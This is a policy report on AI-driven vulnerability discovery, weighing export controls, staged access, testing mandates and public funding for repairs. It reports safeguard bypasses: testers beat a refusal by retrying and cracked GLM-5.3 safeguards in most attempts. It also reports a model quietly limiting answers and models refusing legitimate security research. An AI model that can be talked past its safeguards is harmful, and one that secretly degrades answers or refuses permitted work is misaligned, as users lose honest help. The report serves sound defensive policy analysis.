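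An experiment from October suggests what defenders face once the time runs out. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, producing working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. In the Unpacker example, users face this danger between the volunteer's patch on day 20 and the company's update on day 45. A software maker that uses its head start to learn to ship updates faster will still benefit after the head start ends.

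AISI notes that developers of closed models can also detect misuse, strengthen safeguards when someone finds a hole, ban users and withdraw a model, and that they permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. The safeguards that remain in open-weight models are often weak. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against protected Claude models, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

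A government that delays a harmless model can reverse its decision within weeks, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are published, so there is a case for caution even if a model is probably harmless. Tests before release will not always show whether a model is dangerous, because someone with better tools or more computing power may later get more out of it than its developer did. Riegler and colleagues think people in the policy debate expect too much of access restrictions, but they accept that this uncertainty makes restrictions a rational hedge.

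Events since August partly test how much the delay was worth. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had come out in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed. By the end of October, after reports of critical flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software, he was less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his argument but thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

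Lambert's original argument overlooks that defenders had been patching for almost five months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so its quiet first weeks do not show what an equally strong model would have done to unpatched software in April. The NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, just after Z.ai published the weights, which is consistent with the delay having held attacks back. But this is weak evidence too, because the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses that much less capable models could probably have found.

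### What defenders lose

A restriction also keeps the model from every defender who is not on the approved list. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led more than 100 experts in protesting against the June order. SC Media reported that they addressed their letter to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. According to Ortutay, the signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones. They added that Chinese models were only months behind and that China's government probably had stronger ones in private.

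These claims are in tension. If other models are almost as good, a ban does little to hinder either attackers or defenders, because both can switch. Switching is still harder for defenders, because a hospital or bank has to check a new supplier before sending it any code, while a criminal doesn't. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from disruption and uncertainty, so the letter is a stronger argument against sudden orders than against staged access with a timetable.

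Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (2026) that the June order risked wasting a head start. In the spring the White House had hoped that American companies and agencies would use the new models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had anything similar. Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have the models, even if some attackers get them too. He also wants the government to pay for access when developers will not, and he expects developers to become less willing to do so as they prepare to go public.

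Whether wide access is worth the risk depends on how fast defenders can use it to get patches installed. Ferren compares it with open-source software and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), because both make systems safer even though they expose weaknesses. The comparison works well for software makers, who can find a flaw and ship an update, but less well for operators, who have not sped up installation and would mostly receive a longer queue of patches.

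Ferren also argues that allies will not build their defences on a product that its developer can weaken in secret or that Washington can cut off without warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. Anthropic had also damaged trust by letting Fable 5 quietly limit its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model, though the company apologised. Ferren does not show that any ally has switched, but a government choosing a supplier for the next ten years would be foolish to ignore what happened in June.

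*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) opposes nearly all such restrictions. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the systems under attack. He also expects serious attackers to avoid closed models, where staff can spot and block them, so selling these models widely would mostly help defenders. The NCSC found that some attackers now reach commercial models through illegal resellers, which weakens this last point. Saxe wrote on 1 July, before the autumn rise in attacks, that no crisis had arrived.

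Rules can hamper security researchers without mentioning them. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills from seven American states; four of the bills have become law. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks. They don't make researchers liable, but they don't protect authorised research either. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", with no exception for attacks the system's owner has agreed to. A developer with a legal duty to reduce that risk has one more reason to refuse a borderline request, and refusing takes less work than checking whether a researcher has permission.

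Connecticut's law avoids part of the problem because it counts only unauthorised access as a cyberattack. An authorised penetration test is therefore not one of the risks a developer must plan for, though the developer may still refuse to help with one. Disclose.io calls the laws' effect on research an inference. AI companies were refusing such requests before any of these laws existed, and critics of Fable 5 complained that it passed every question about cyber security to a weaker model. Nobody seems to have measured how much legitimate work these refusals stop, or how much of that is due to the laws.

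### What export controls can still reach

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. A closed model has an obvious chokepoint because every user connects to computers the developer controls, so the June order could take two models away from users everywhere. Nobody could do that to GLM-5.3, because copies of it are on private machines around the world.

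A government can still stop developers in its own country from publishing weights. In the United States, this would now achieve very little. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the US government banned American open-weight releases, attackers could keep using better Chinese models. It debated a ban in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

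A ban on American open-weight models would also risk making democratic countries more dependent on Chinese ones. Saxe asks readers to imagine that most AI work in these countries ran on models under China's indirect control, which were executing commands on important servers. He thinks this danger far outweighs the help American open-weight models would give criminals. He offers no measurements, but companies that want to run a model on their own computers already have a reason to pick a Chinese one.

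The remaining option is to restrict access to the advanced chips that developers need to train new models. Ferren criticized the June order, but he wants the Commerce Department to close the loopholes through which Chinese firms get American-designed chips. If this worked, it would lengthen the lag of future models. It would do little about models that are already public, because they are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models in its comparison.

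Smugglers also get around chip controls. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up. Gomes fears that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled hardware and unmonitored models, and would prefer to build safety checks into the chips themselves. Even if manufacturers agreed, existing chips without these checks would stay in use for years. Chinese models might have caught up sooner without the existing controls, so the smuggling doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

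### Choosing who counts as a defender

Differential access is meant to keep the head start without a general ban. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts AI abilities by how much harm they could do. Developers would promote low-risk abilities to everyone and give medium-risk ones to a controlled group, with defenders first. Only a few selected defenders would get the most dangerous abilities, which are comparable to those of state hackers. The government would help by testing models, paying for defensive research and rewarding developers that support important defenders.

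DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai also restricted access, but only until it published the model's weights.

Deciding which defenders should get access is difficult. IAPS would judge them by how securely they can use a model and how much society depends on them. Large security companies do well on both counts. A small hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have nobody who can keep a dangerous tool secure. Unpacker's maintainer is a volunteer with no employer to vouch for him, although thousands of products contain his code. Z.ai made a similar complaint about the closed American models when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing, as Baptista and Chen reported, that small security teams and open-source developers should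 have advanced tools too.

A longer access list would be fairer but harder to guard. Ferren writes that unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models before the June order, and that this was one reason the White House changed course. Identity checks also confirm only who a user is, not how they will use the model. A professional who tests clients' networks can use the same requests to attack somebody else's.

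Some defenders could benefit from the model without qualifying for access to it. A trusted organisation could run it on Unpacker's code and send the maintainer a private report. Ferren wants the government to arrange such tests for widely used open-source projects and industrial control systems. The maintainer would still have to find the time to write the patch.

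## Mandatory security testing

Staged access lets chosen defenders search for flaws with a strong model but doesn't require them to. A testing mandate can require a maker to test its product before selling it, or an operator to test the systems it already runs. A law can instead accept a supplier's signed statement, called an attestation, that it followed secure practices when it wrote the software. An attestation doesn't itself uncover flaws, but a manager who has to sign one may first ask the engineers useful questions.

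### Product testing under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a 2024 regulation, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It bars makers from selling a product with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" and requires them to run "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. They must also keep reports of their tests for the authorities and list at least the product's main components. The company would have learned from such a list that it was shipping Unpacker.

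The CRA requires testing but doesn't prescribe a method, set a minimum number of hours or require a penetration test. Its sales ban covers only known flaws, so it hardly affects a maker that has barely looked for them. The duty to test closes this gap only if regulators can say what makes a test effective.

Before selling a product, the maker must show that it meets the requirements, in a procedure called conformity assessment. Most makers can assess themselves. The CRA demands more for products whose failure would endanger other systems:

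| Type of product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anything not on the CRA's lists, such as the hospital's appointment system | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, home routers | The maker, if it fully applies official standards or holds a suitable EU certificate; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme |
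| Critical | Smartcards, gateways for smart electricity meters | An EU certification scheme where the Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

As an exception, makers of open-source products on the "important" lists can assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation. Mozilla could do this for Firefox, even though browsers are in class I.

An outside body, which the law calls a notified body, can examine one type of product by reading the maker's documentation, inspecting samples of critical parts and carrying out "appropriate examinations and tests". Alternatively, it can audit the maker's whole system for developing and testing products, including a visit to the premises. Neither procedure explicitly requires the body to try to break into the product, and the evidence it examines can include results from the maker's own laboratory. After examining a product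 type, the body may release its report only if the maker agrees, so the hospital's purchasing office may never see it.

The testing and conformity rules apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Preparations are running late. The rules for appointing notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026, but no country had yet designated one, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies Started to Apply* (2026). EU countries are supposed to aim to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026.

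The standards are also late. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) describes a two-month delay to the drafts due in 2026. Seventeen draft standards for particular products, from routers to connected toys, were in formal approval in the autumn, according to *Where the CRA stands today* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). The Commission expects more standards on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the rules apply in full.

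The two delays make each other worse. The maker of a class I product can do its own assessment only if a relevant standard or certification scheme exists. If the standard for routers isn't ready, every router maker will need a notified body at the same time, and there may be too few notified bodies. Some products would then reach the market late for reasons unrelated to their security.

### A threat-led penetration test, step by step

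A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks and insurers in the EU since January 2025. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Authorities also select firms, mostly large ones, for a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. In such a test, hired attackers copy the methods of the criminals or spies most likely to target the firm. They attack its live systems, and its security staff don't know it is a test.

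Technical standards that the EU adopted in 2025 set out the procedure. The authority first notifies a bank, which appoints a small control team. Almost no one else in the bank knows about the test. The team proposes the scope by listing the bank's critical functions, such as payments, and the systems that support them, including any run by outside suppliers. The authority must approve the scope, so the bank can't simply leave out its weakest system.

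An outside company then gathers threat intelligence. It works out who would want to attack this bank and how, and looks for material that a real attacker could use, such as leaked passwords, exposed servers or staff details on social media. It uses these findings to write attack scenarios, and the control team chooses at least three.

The covert attack lasts at least twelve weeks, so the testers have time to move slowly and avoid notice, as skilled intruders do. If they get stuck, the control team can help them past an obstacle, perhaps by giving them an ordinary employee's login. The testers can then find out what a real attacker could do after getting past the same obstacle. The control team can also halt the attack if it threatens to disrupt the bank.

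Afterwards the control team tells the security staff what happened. The testers write a report on how they got in and how far they went, and the defenders write one on what they noticed and did. The two sides then replay the attack together. The replay is often the most useful part for the defenders because they can see which of their alarms should have gone off.

The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. The plan explains the cause of each weakness, what the bank will do about it and by when, and who is responsible. The authority then issues a certificate that authorities in other EU countries accept, so the bank doesn't have to repeat the test in each country where it works. But the certificate confirms only that the test followed the rules, so a bank can receive one even if its defences failed completely.

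### What testers find in British finance

The United Kingdom has run similar tests for longer, through a programme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), one of the yearly summaries that British regulators publish, marked the programme's tenth anniversary. The Bank's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) reports 469 successful attack tactics across 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets.

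Many of the weaknesses were basic. Testers found unpatched and badly configured systems, passwords in spreadsheets and open folders, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. Some firms had not separated their most important systems from the rest of the network, and some had tuned their monitoring so poorly that they missed the early stages of the attack. These firms are among the most important in British finance, and most have far more money for security than a hospital. Most of the weaknesses were not product flaws, so testing by software makers would not have found them.

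FIN (2024), a news service for financial institutions, reported that the previous year's review had also found continued gaps in basic defences. The Bank of England explains that firms often fix a particular weakness without addressing its cause. For example, a firm without a good record of its machines will patch the server that the testers broke into but overlook another just like it.

The regulators do not publish how many findings firms repaired, though the 2025 review advises firms to give each repair an owner and a deadline and to check afterwards that it reduced the risk. The same weaknesses recur, but this is only weak evidence that firms neglect repairs, because the tests do not cover the same firms each year. Regulators receive repair plans after these tests and could publish the share of findings closed after a year without naming firms, which would be a better measure of the programme's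 value than another list of common weaknesses.

### Attestation and its end in Washington

A test like this takes months and expert staff. Attestation is far cheaper, and the US government tried it on a large scale. In 2020, Russian spies broke into federal agencies' networks through a routine update from the software company SolarWinds. President Biden responded in 2021 with an executive order on software security, and in September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose makers had attested to secure development practices.

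In March 2024, the cybersecurity agency CISA published a standard form that a company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign. The signer confirmed, among other things, that the company used automated tools or something comparable to check for vulnerabilities before each release and had a process for dealing with any it found. Anyone who knowingly lied risked prosecution. A company that could not confirm everything could submit a plan for meeting the remaining requirements.

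The scheme was weak because agencies mostly had to take the company's word. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to draft rules requiring suppliers to send evidence with the form and CISA to check it. President Trump dropped that plan in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement itself, saying the process was burdensome and unproven and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form, but each now decides how to judge the software it buys.

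The description "unproven" was fair, since nobody seems to have measured whether signing the form made software safer. But the government had already dropped the checks that could have shown whether the signed statements were true. That left mostly the threat of punishment for lying, which was weak without inspections.

CSIS proposes using the same purchasing power to enforce regularly updated baseline requirements for the software agencies buy. It wants the White House to ask companies with experience of the strongest models, such as the members of Project Glasswing, to help agencies write the requirements, which would bind suppliers and federal contractors six months later. This is better than a fixed form because the requirements could keep up with what attackers can do, although some of the companies helping to write them would also be selling software to the government.

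### What AI did for Firefox

Testing mandates have always had to balance thoroughness against cost, because thorough testing needed scarce experts. AI has quickly changed this, as Mozilla's work on Firefox shows. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every one of them. However, no human team could have found so many in that time.

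Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, according to VPNCentral's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April*. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Mozilla found another 111 through other internal work, including further searches with Mythos, other AI models and older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. Professionals had examined Firefox for two decades, and it still had hundreds of flaws.

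Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that such defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Later searches have found more. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported that the October release fixed 167 security flaws, which OpenAI's tools had helped find. In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

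These figures are not strictly comparable over time, because some flaws may be in new code, the reports may overlap, and Mozilla has changed how it counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many internally found flaws under one public identification number and now lists each separately. They warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security, partly because makers don't have to assign numbers to flaws they find themselves. A regulator that ranked products by published flaws would therefore penalize the makers that search hardest and report most openly.

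### A law that requires an AI search

If AI can search software for flaws this cheaply, a law could require every maker to run such a search before release. Few people have proposed exactly this. CSIS comes closest, asking Congress to require "or at least" encourage organisations to find and patch vulnerabilities and to adopt AI-enabled defences. But its proposal covers government and civilian networks generally, and doesn't set a test that products must pass before sale.

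The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges but does not require operators in critical sectors to start using available AI models, including open-source ones, to detect vulnerabilities. It also encourages governments, without obliging them, to use part of an EU emergency reserve of private security services for automated penetration tests.

Courts may instead impose a duty to test. Hans de Vries, a senior official at the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, said in May that companies could no longer claim not to have known about a flaw in their software, because AI tools can now reveal it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026) reported that he expects companies that miss such flaws to face lawsuits. He overstates what the tools can do, since Mozilla's browser, despite the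 resources behind it, still had unknown flaws in November. But a judge could reasonably ask why a company had not run an inexpensive search for flaws.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act might not need an amendment, because it already requires "effective" tests. By December 2027, a regulator could hardly call a test effective if it found far fewer flaws than a cheap AI model would. The official standards could specify what counts as effective by describing an adequate search, but that would raise several problems that a general duty avoids.

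One risk of mandatory testing is false reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* recalls that, only months earlier, open-source projects saw AI-generated reports mostly as unwanted "slop". Anyone could produce a plausible report in minutes, but the recipient needed far longer to find out that it was wrong. In Mozilla's own searches, the model had to support each finding with a test case, which engineers then reviewed. A mandate should likewise count only findings with a working demonstration. Otherwise, software makers could satisfy the law by generating thousands of unchecked warnings, and would probably send many of them to volunteer maintainers.

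The standard of search is harder to set. A rule could name an approved model, but that model would be outdated within months and could suddenly become unavailable, as the June export order showed. Naming a model would also do little to ensure the quality of the search, because Riegler and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the tools around the model. A rule could instead require a minimum amount of computing, which is easy to check but rewards wasteful searches.

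Testing mandates seem better when they measure results. A testing body could plant flaws in a copy of the product and measure what share of them the maker's search finds. It would have to keep changing the flaws, since makers would otherwise tune their tools to the test. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody has shown that such a score predicts how secure a product will be in use.

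Even a good testing standard becomes outdated as models improve. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus, had found 22 security flaws in Firefox before Mythos Preview helped find 271. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in model. Still, a maker that had fixed the 22 flaws Opus found and received a certificate would have been selling a product with hundreds of flaws that attackers with a newer model could find.

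The CRA partly provides for this. A notified body that has certified a product type must follow changes in the state of the art and decide whether they require a new investigation, and the maker must keep testing the product. But product changes that may affect conformity need the body's additional approval, which could delay patches for flaws that a new search finds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes guidance from July that reduces the risk that routine security fixes will cause disproportionate compliance work.

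For operators, the gap between tests is the bigger problem. A bank tested under DORA's procedure in 2026 may not be tested that way again until 2029, and attackers will have had many new models by then. New York's financial regulator requires penetration tests every year, but even that is slow at the present rate of change. Automated tests could fill the gaps. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026), CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, describes an AI penetration-testing system it has built.

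However, letting an AI model attack live systems is riskier than letting it read code. The British NCSC advises organisations to limit what a model can access when it searches for vulnerabilities and ideally to use it only in test or development environments, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. DORA requires tests on live systems because copies rarely reproduce the forgotten accounts and careless helpdesks that let attackers in. For now, a sensible division would be frequent AI searches on copies and occasional human-led attacks on live systems.

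### Whether findings lead to repairs

Critics object that testing mandates produce paperwork and a list of flaws, but no repairs. AI makes this objection more serious because it finds more flaws. The European Commission writes that AI-enabled discovery is advancing faster than AI-assisted repair, which gives attackers an advantage. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue that the real challenge is making sure patches work and installing them safely.

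A list of unrepaired flaws can do harm, because an attacker who steals it can use it as a guide, and producing it takes staff time that could have gone into repairs. Whether a mandate leads to this harm depends largely on the legal consequences of finding a flaw.

Under the American attestation scheme, companies stated whether they had a process for dealing with the flaws they found, but no official saw the flaws or the repairs. The objection is largely right about such schemes.

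DORA imposes more duties to repair what testing finds. After a threat-led test, a firm must send the authority a repair plan. It must also have procedures to remedy every problem that any of its tests reveals, and must check internally that it has fully dealt with each one. Supervisors can ask for proof. These duties link testing to repair, but they rely on supervisors following up, and outsiders can't tell how often they do. The CBEST reviews suggest that firms repair individual weaknesses but often leave the causes in place.

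The CRA has the most direct link between test findings and sales, because it bans selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Once a test reveals an exploitable flaw, the maker knows about it and the ban applies. AI strengthens this link because models can now often write a working exploit for a flaw that a maker could once have argued was only theoretical. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater control over a computer.

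The ban is less strict in practice than it sounds. According to *Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's July guidance gives the maker some discretion when an exploitable flaw turns up shortly before release. The maker may weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule, considering how severe the flaw is and how easily attackers could use it. It might have a good reason not to fix the flaw at once, for example if a slightly later update would fix several others too. Cost, commercial strategy and appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons by themselves, and the maker should be able to justify its decision afterwards.

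Some flexibility is necessary, because a maker that searches with a strong model may find new flaws every week and could otherwise never release anything. But makers still have a reason to search less. The company behind the appointment system can sell at once if it runs a weak test and finds nothing, whereas if a strong test finds forty flaws, it has to repair them or defend each decision to wait. A mandate that ties findings to repair therefore also needs a minimum standard for testing, or it will penalise the makers that search most thoroughly.

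Mozilla hardly needed such pressure. It searched for flaws voluntarily, and since September it has released new versions of Firefox more often so that fixes reach users sooner. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, expects other software makers to be keen to use AI to remove vulnerabilities from their products. A mandate would make the most difference at companies that lack engineers like Mozilla's, because they can now afford to search for flaws but may not be able to afford the staff to fix them.

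## Public money for finding and fixing flaws

A government can pay people to find flaws or to fix them. Paying for discovery no longer looks like the better bargain. In 2019 curl, a free data-transfer program used in many products, began offering cash rewards for reports of security flaws. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) counts 81 genuine flaws found for a little over $90,000, or about $1,100 each. But by early July 2025 only about 5 percent of that year's reports were genuine, and about a fifth of all submissions were AI-generated junk. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the rewards in January 2026. *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that curl left the platform that handled its reports, but went back a month later because GitHub and email worked less well.

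### Why repair is now the scarce step

The reports have since become much better and harder to ignore. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, dates the change to spring 2026. He says in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) that maintainers now face a flood of real findings. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

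In November 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft published the results of a pilot to help open-source maintainers. The pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a fix before writing privately to the maintainers. The checking took about two days per project.

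By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws in their code, and 14 of the fixes had gone out in official releases. Most users could install only those 14, and nobody has reported how many did. Experts had confirmed all 99 flaws, so the count is much more reliable than a count of raw findings, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many others the model missed. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how much faster maintainers fix a flaw when the report comes with a checked solution. Also, the six projects had already received money from a GitHub security fund, which probably makes them better organised than most.

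A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could start. At that rate, OpenSSL's 70 messages a month would take one or two working weeks to read, although some are only enquiries. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six, said that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixes depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

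The security company Trail of Bits keeps a public tally of flaws it has reported to open-source projects with the help of AI. By August 2026 it had filed 2,036 reports on 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of these, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. The other 1,357 reports had neither an accepted nor a pending fix. Some of these need no fix because reviewers closed them, but the backlog is still large.

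Athena, a coalition that the software security company Chainguard unveiled in mid-June, reported more than 20,000 findings and more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects that month. These totals don't show what share of the flaws was fixed, because the findings may include duplicates and false alarms, and one patch can remove several flaws. The patch count may also overstate the coalition's progress, because a flaw stays in the version that most people download until a maintainer accepts the patch.

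AI can write patches, but repair is still limited by the attention of the few people who know the code and have its users' trust. Public money for repair is useful so far as it gets more of that attention. A model might write a patch for Unpacker in a minute, but the maintainer then has to judge whether it removes the whole flaw, whether it breaks archives that people open every day, and whether he can look after the new code for years. Even a finished patch can wait, as the 213 fixes in Trail of Bits' queue show.

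### Contracts with maintainers

The best-known public funder is Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which the federal government set up in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund. It pays to maintain open-source software that many other programs depend on. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects. That averages a little under €400,000 per project, enough to pay an experienced engineer for perhaps three or four years. The amounts vary widely. GNOME, a desktop for Linux, received €1 million, and the operating system FreeBSD received €686,400.

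The agency commissions work instead of making donations. A project proposes specific tasks, such as adding automatic tests, replacing an outdated component or improving how it releases updates, and is paid as it delivers them, so taxpayers can check what their money bought. This suits a backlog of known work better than newly discovered flaws, because nobody can list next month's AI findings in advance. A maintainer needs paid hours with no fixed agenda to deal with those. The agency has begun to offer such hours through a fellowship for individual maintainers, which is probably the better model for an overworked volunteer like Unpacker's maintainer.

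The German agency has also funded searches for flaws, including a 2024 review by outside experts of the core of PHP, the language behind most websites. PHP still needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws in October 2026, after researchers had examined it with AI. The reviewers had not covered all of PHP, so this doesn't show that they did poor work, but an audit, like any one-off test, soon goes out of date.

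GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes the company's private fund, which ties payments directly to "verified security outcomes" and combines them with training and expert advice. A public agency could copy this design, but it would have to choose the outcomes carefully. If it paid per flaw fixed, maintainers would have an incentive to start with the easy ones. Paying for a shorter time between the report of a flaw and the release of a fix would be harder to game and closer to what users need.

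### Prizes for automated repair

The US defence research agency DARPA tried to reduce the work of finding and fixing flaws through its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million for systems that could do both without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams ran their systems on widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

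Those results may overstate how close machines are to fixing flaws as well as they find them. The contest judged a patch mainly by whether it stopped the attack and left the program working in tests, but maintainers require more than that. The lower rate on the real flaws, 11 out of 18, may also be closer to everyday experience, although 18 cases are too few to tell.

The prize had lasting results. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), several members of Team Atlanta, which won the challenge, later joined the Microsoft group that built MDASH, the system used in the GitHub pilot. The organisers also had the finalists publish their systems as open source. A prize is a good way to get a new tool built, since the government pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will succeed. But prizes are poorly suited to funding ongoing work, such as answering OpenSSL's email.

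### Model access and safer languages

A government can also pay for defenders to use the strongest models, as Ferren proposed for cases where developers won't. California's AI Cyber Defense Program, announced on 10 August, is close to this. It should help state bodies and critical infrastructure detect vulnerabilities, harden their networks and respond to attacks, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

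Access to advanced models may, on its own, only shift the delay from finding flaws to fixing them. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because they had found flaws with advanced models and were "not equipped to fix" them. Banks have more money and engineers than almost any other operator. A small software maker with a free subscription would presumably struggle more to fix what it found, so a government that pays for access should probably also pay for some repair work. Paying for both would still be fairly cheap if the work resembled the GitHub pilot. Even if all seven researchers had worked full time for two days on every project, the checking would have taken 84 days of work, less than one per report. But few people can do that work, and the seven in the pilot already work for Microsoft.

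Rewriting old software in a safer programming language removes some flaws before anyone has to find them. Much essential software is in C or C++, which let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access. Attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Newer languages such as Rust block most of them automatically. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of the flaws in its Android operating system in 2019 to 24 percent, mainly because its engineers wrote new code in safer languages, though they left most of the old code unchanged.

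The cheapest step for governments is therefore to pay for new components in a safe language and rewrite only the old ones that face the most danger. DARPA is funding research into tools that translate C into Rust automatically. If they work, the cost of a rewrite will fall sharply, but somebody will still have to check that the new program does what the old one did. A safer language also helps prevent only certain kinds of mistakes. Unpacker's missing check on file names is not a memory error, so a programmer could write the same flaw in Rust.

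### Shared databases

Public money also pays for shared services such as the CVE database, which gives every publicly known flaw its own number so that researchers, software makers and operators in different countries can be sure they mean the same one. Scanning tools use these numbers to show operators which machines need a patch. The American non-profit Mitre runs the database with US federal money. In April 2025 its contract came within a day of expiring before the government extended it.

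Concerns about the system continued after that scare. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports that security leaders from technology companies called it "weirdly fragile" at a conference this year. Other speakers warned that it was buckling under AI-driven threats, old technology and political fights over money. It is hard to think of a better use for a modest sum than keeping the system going. If the numbers arrive late, thousands of operators have to work out for themselves which updates matter.

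### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

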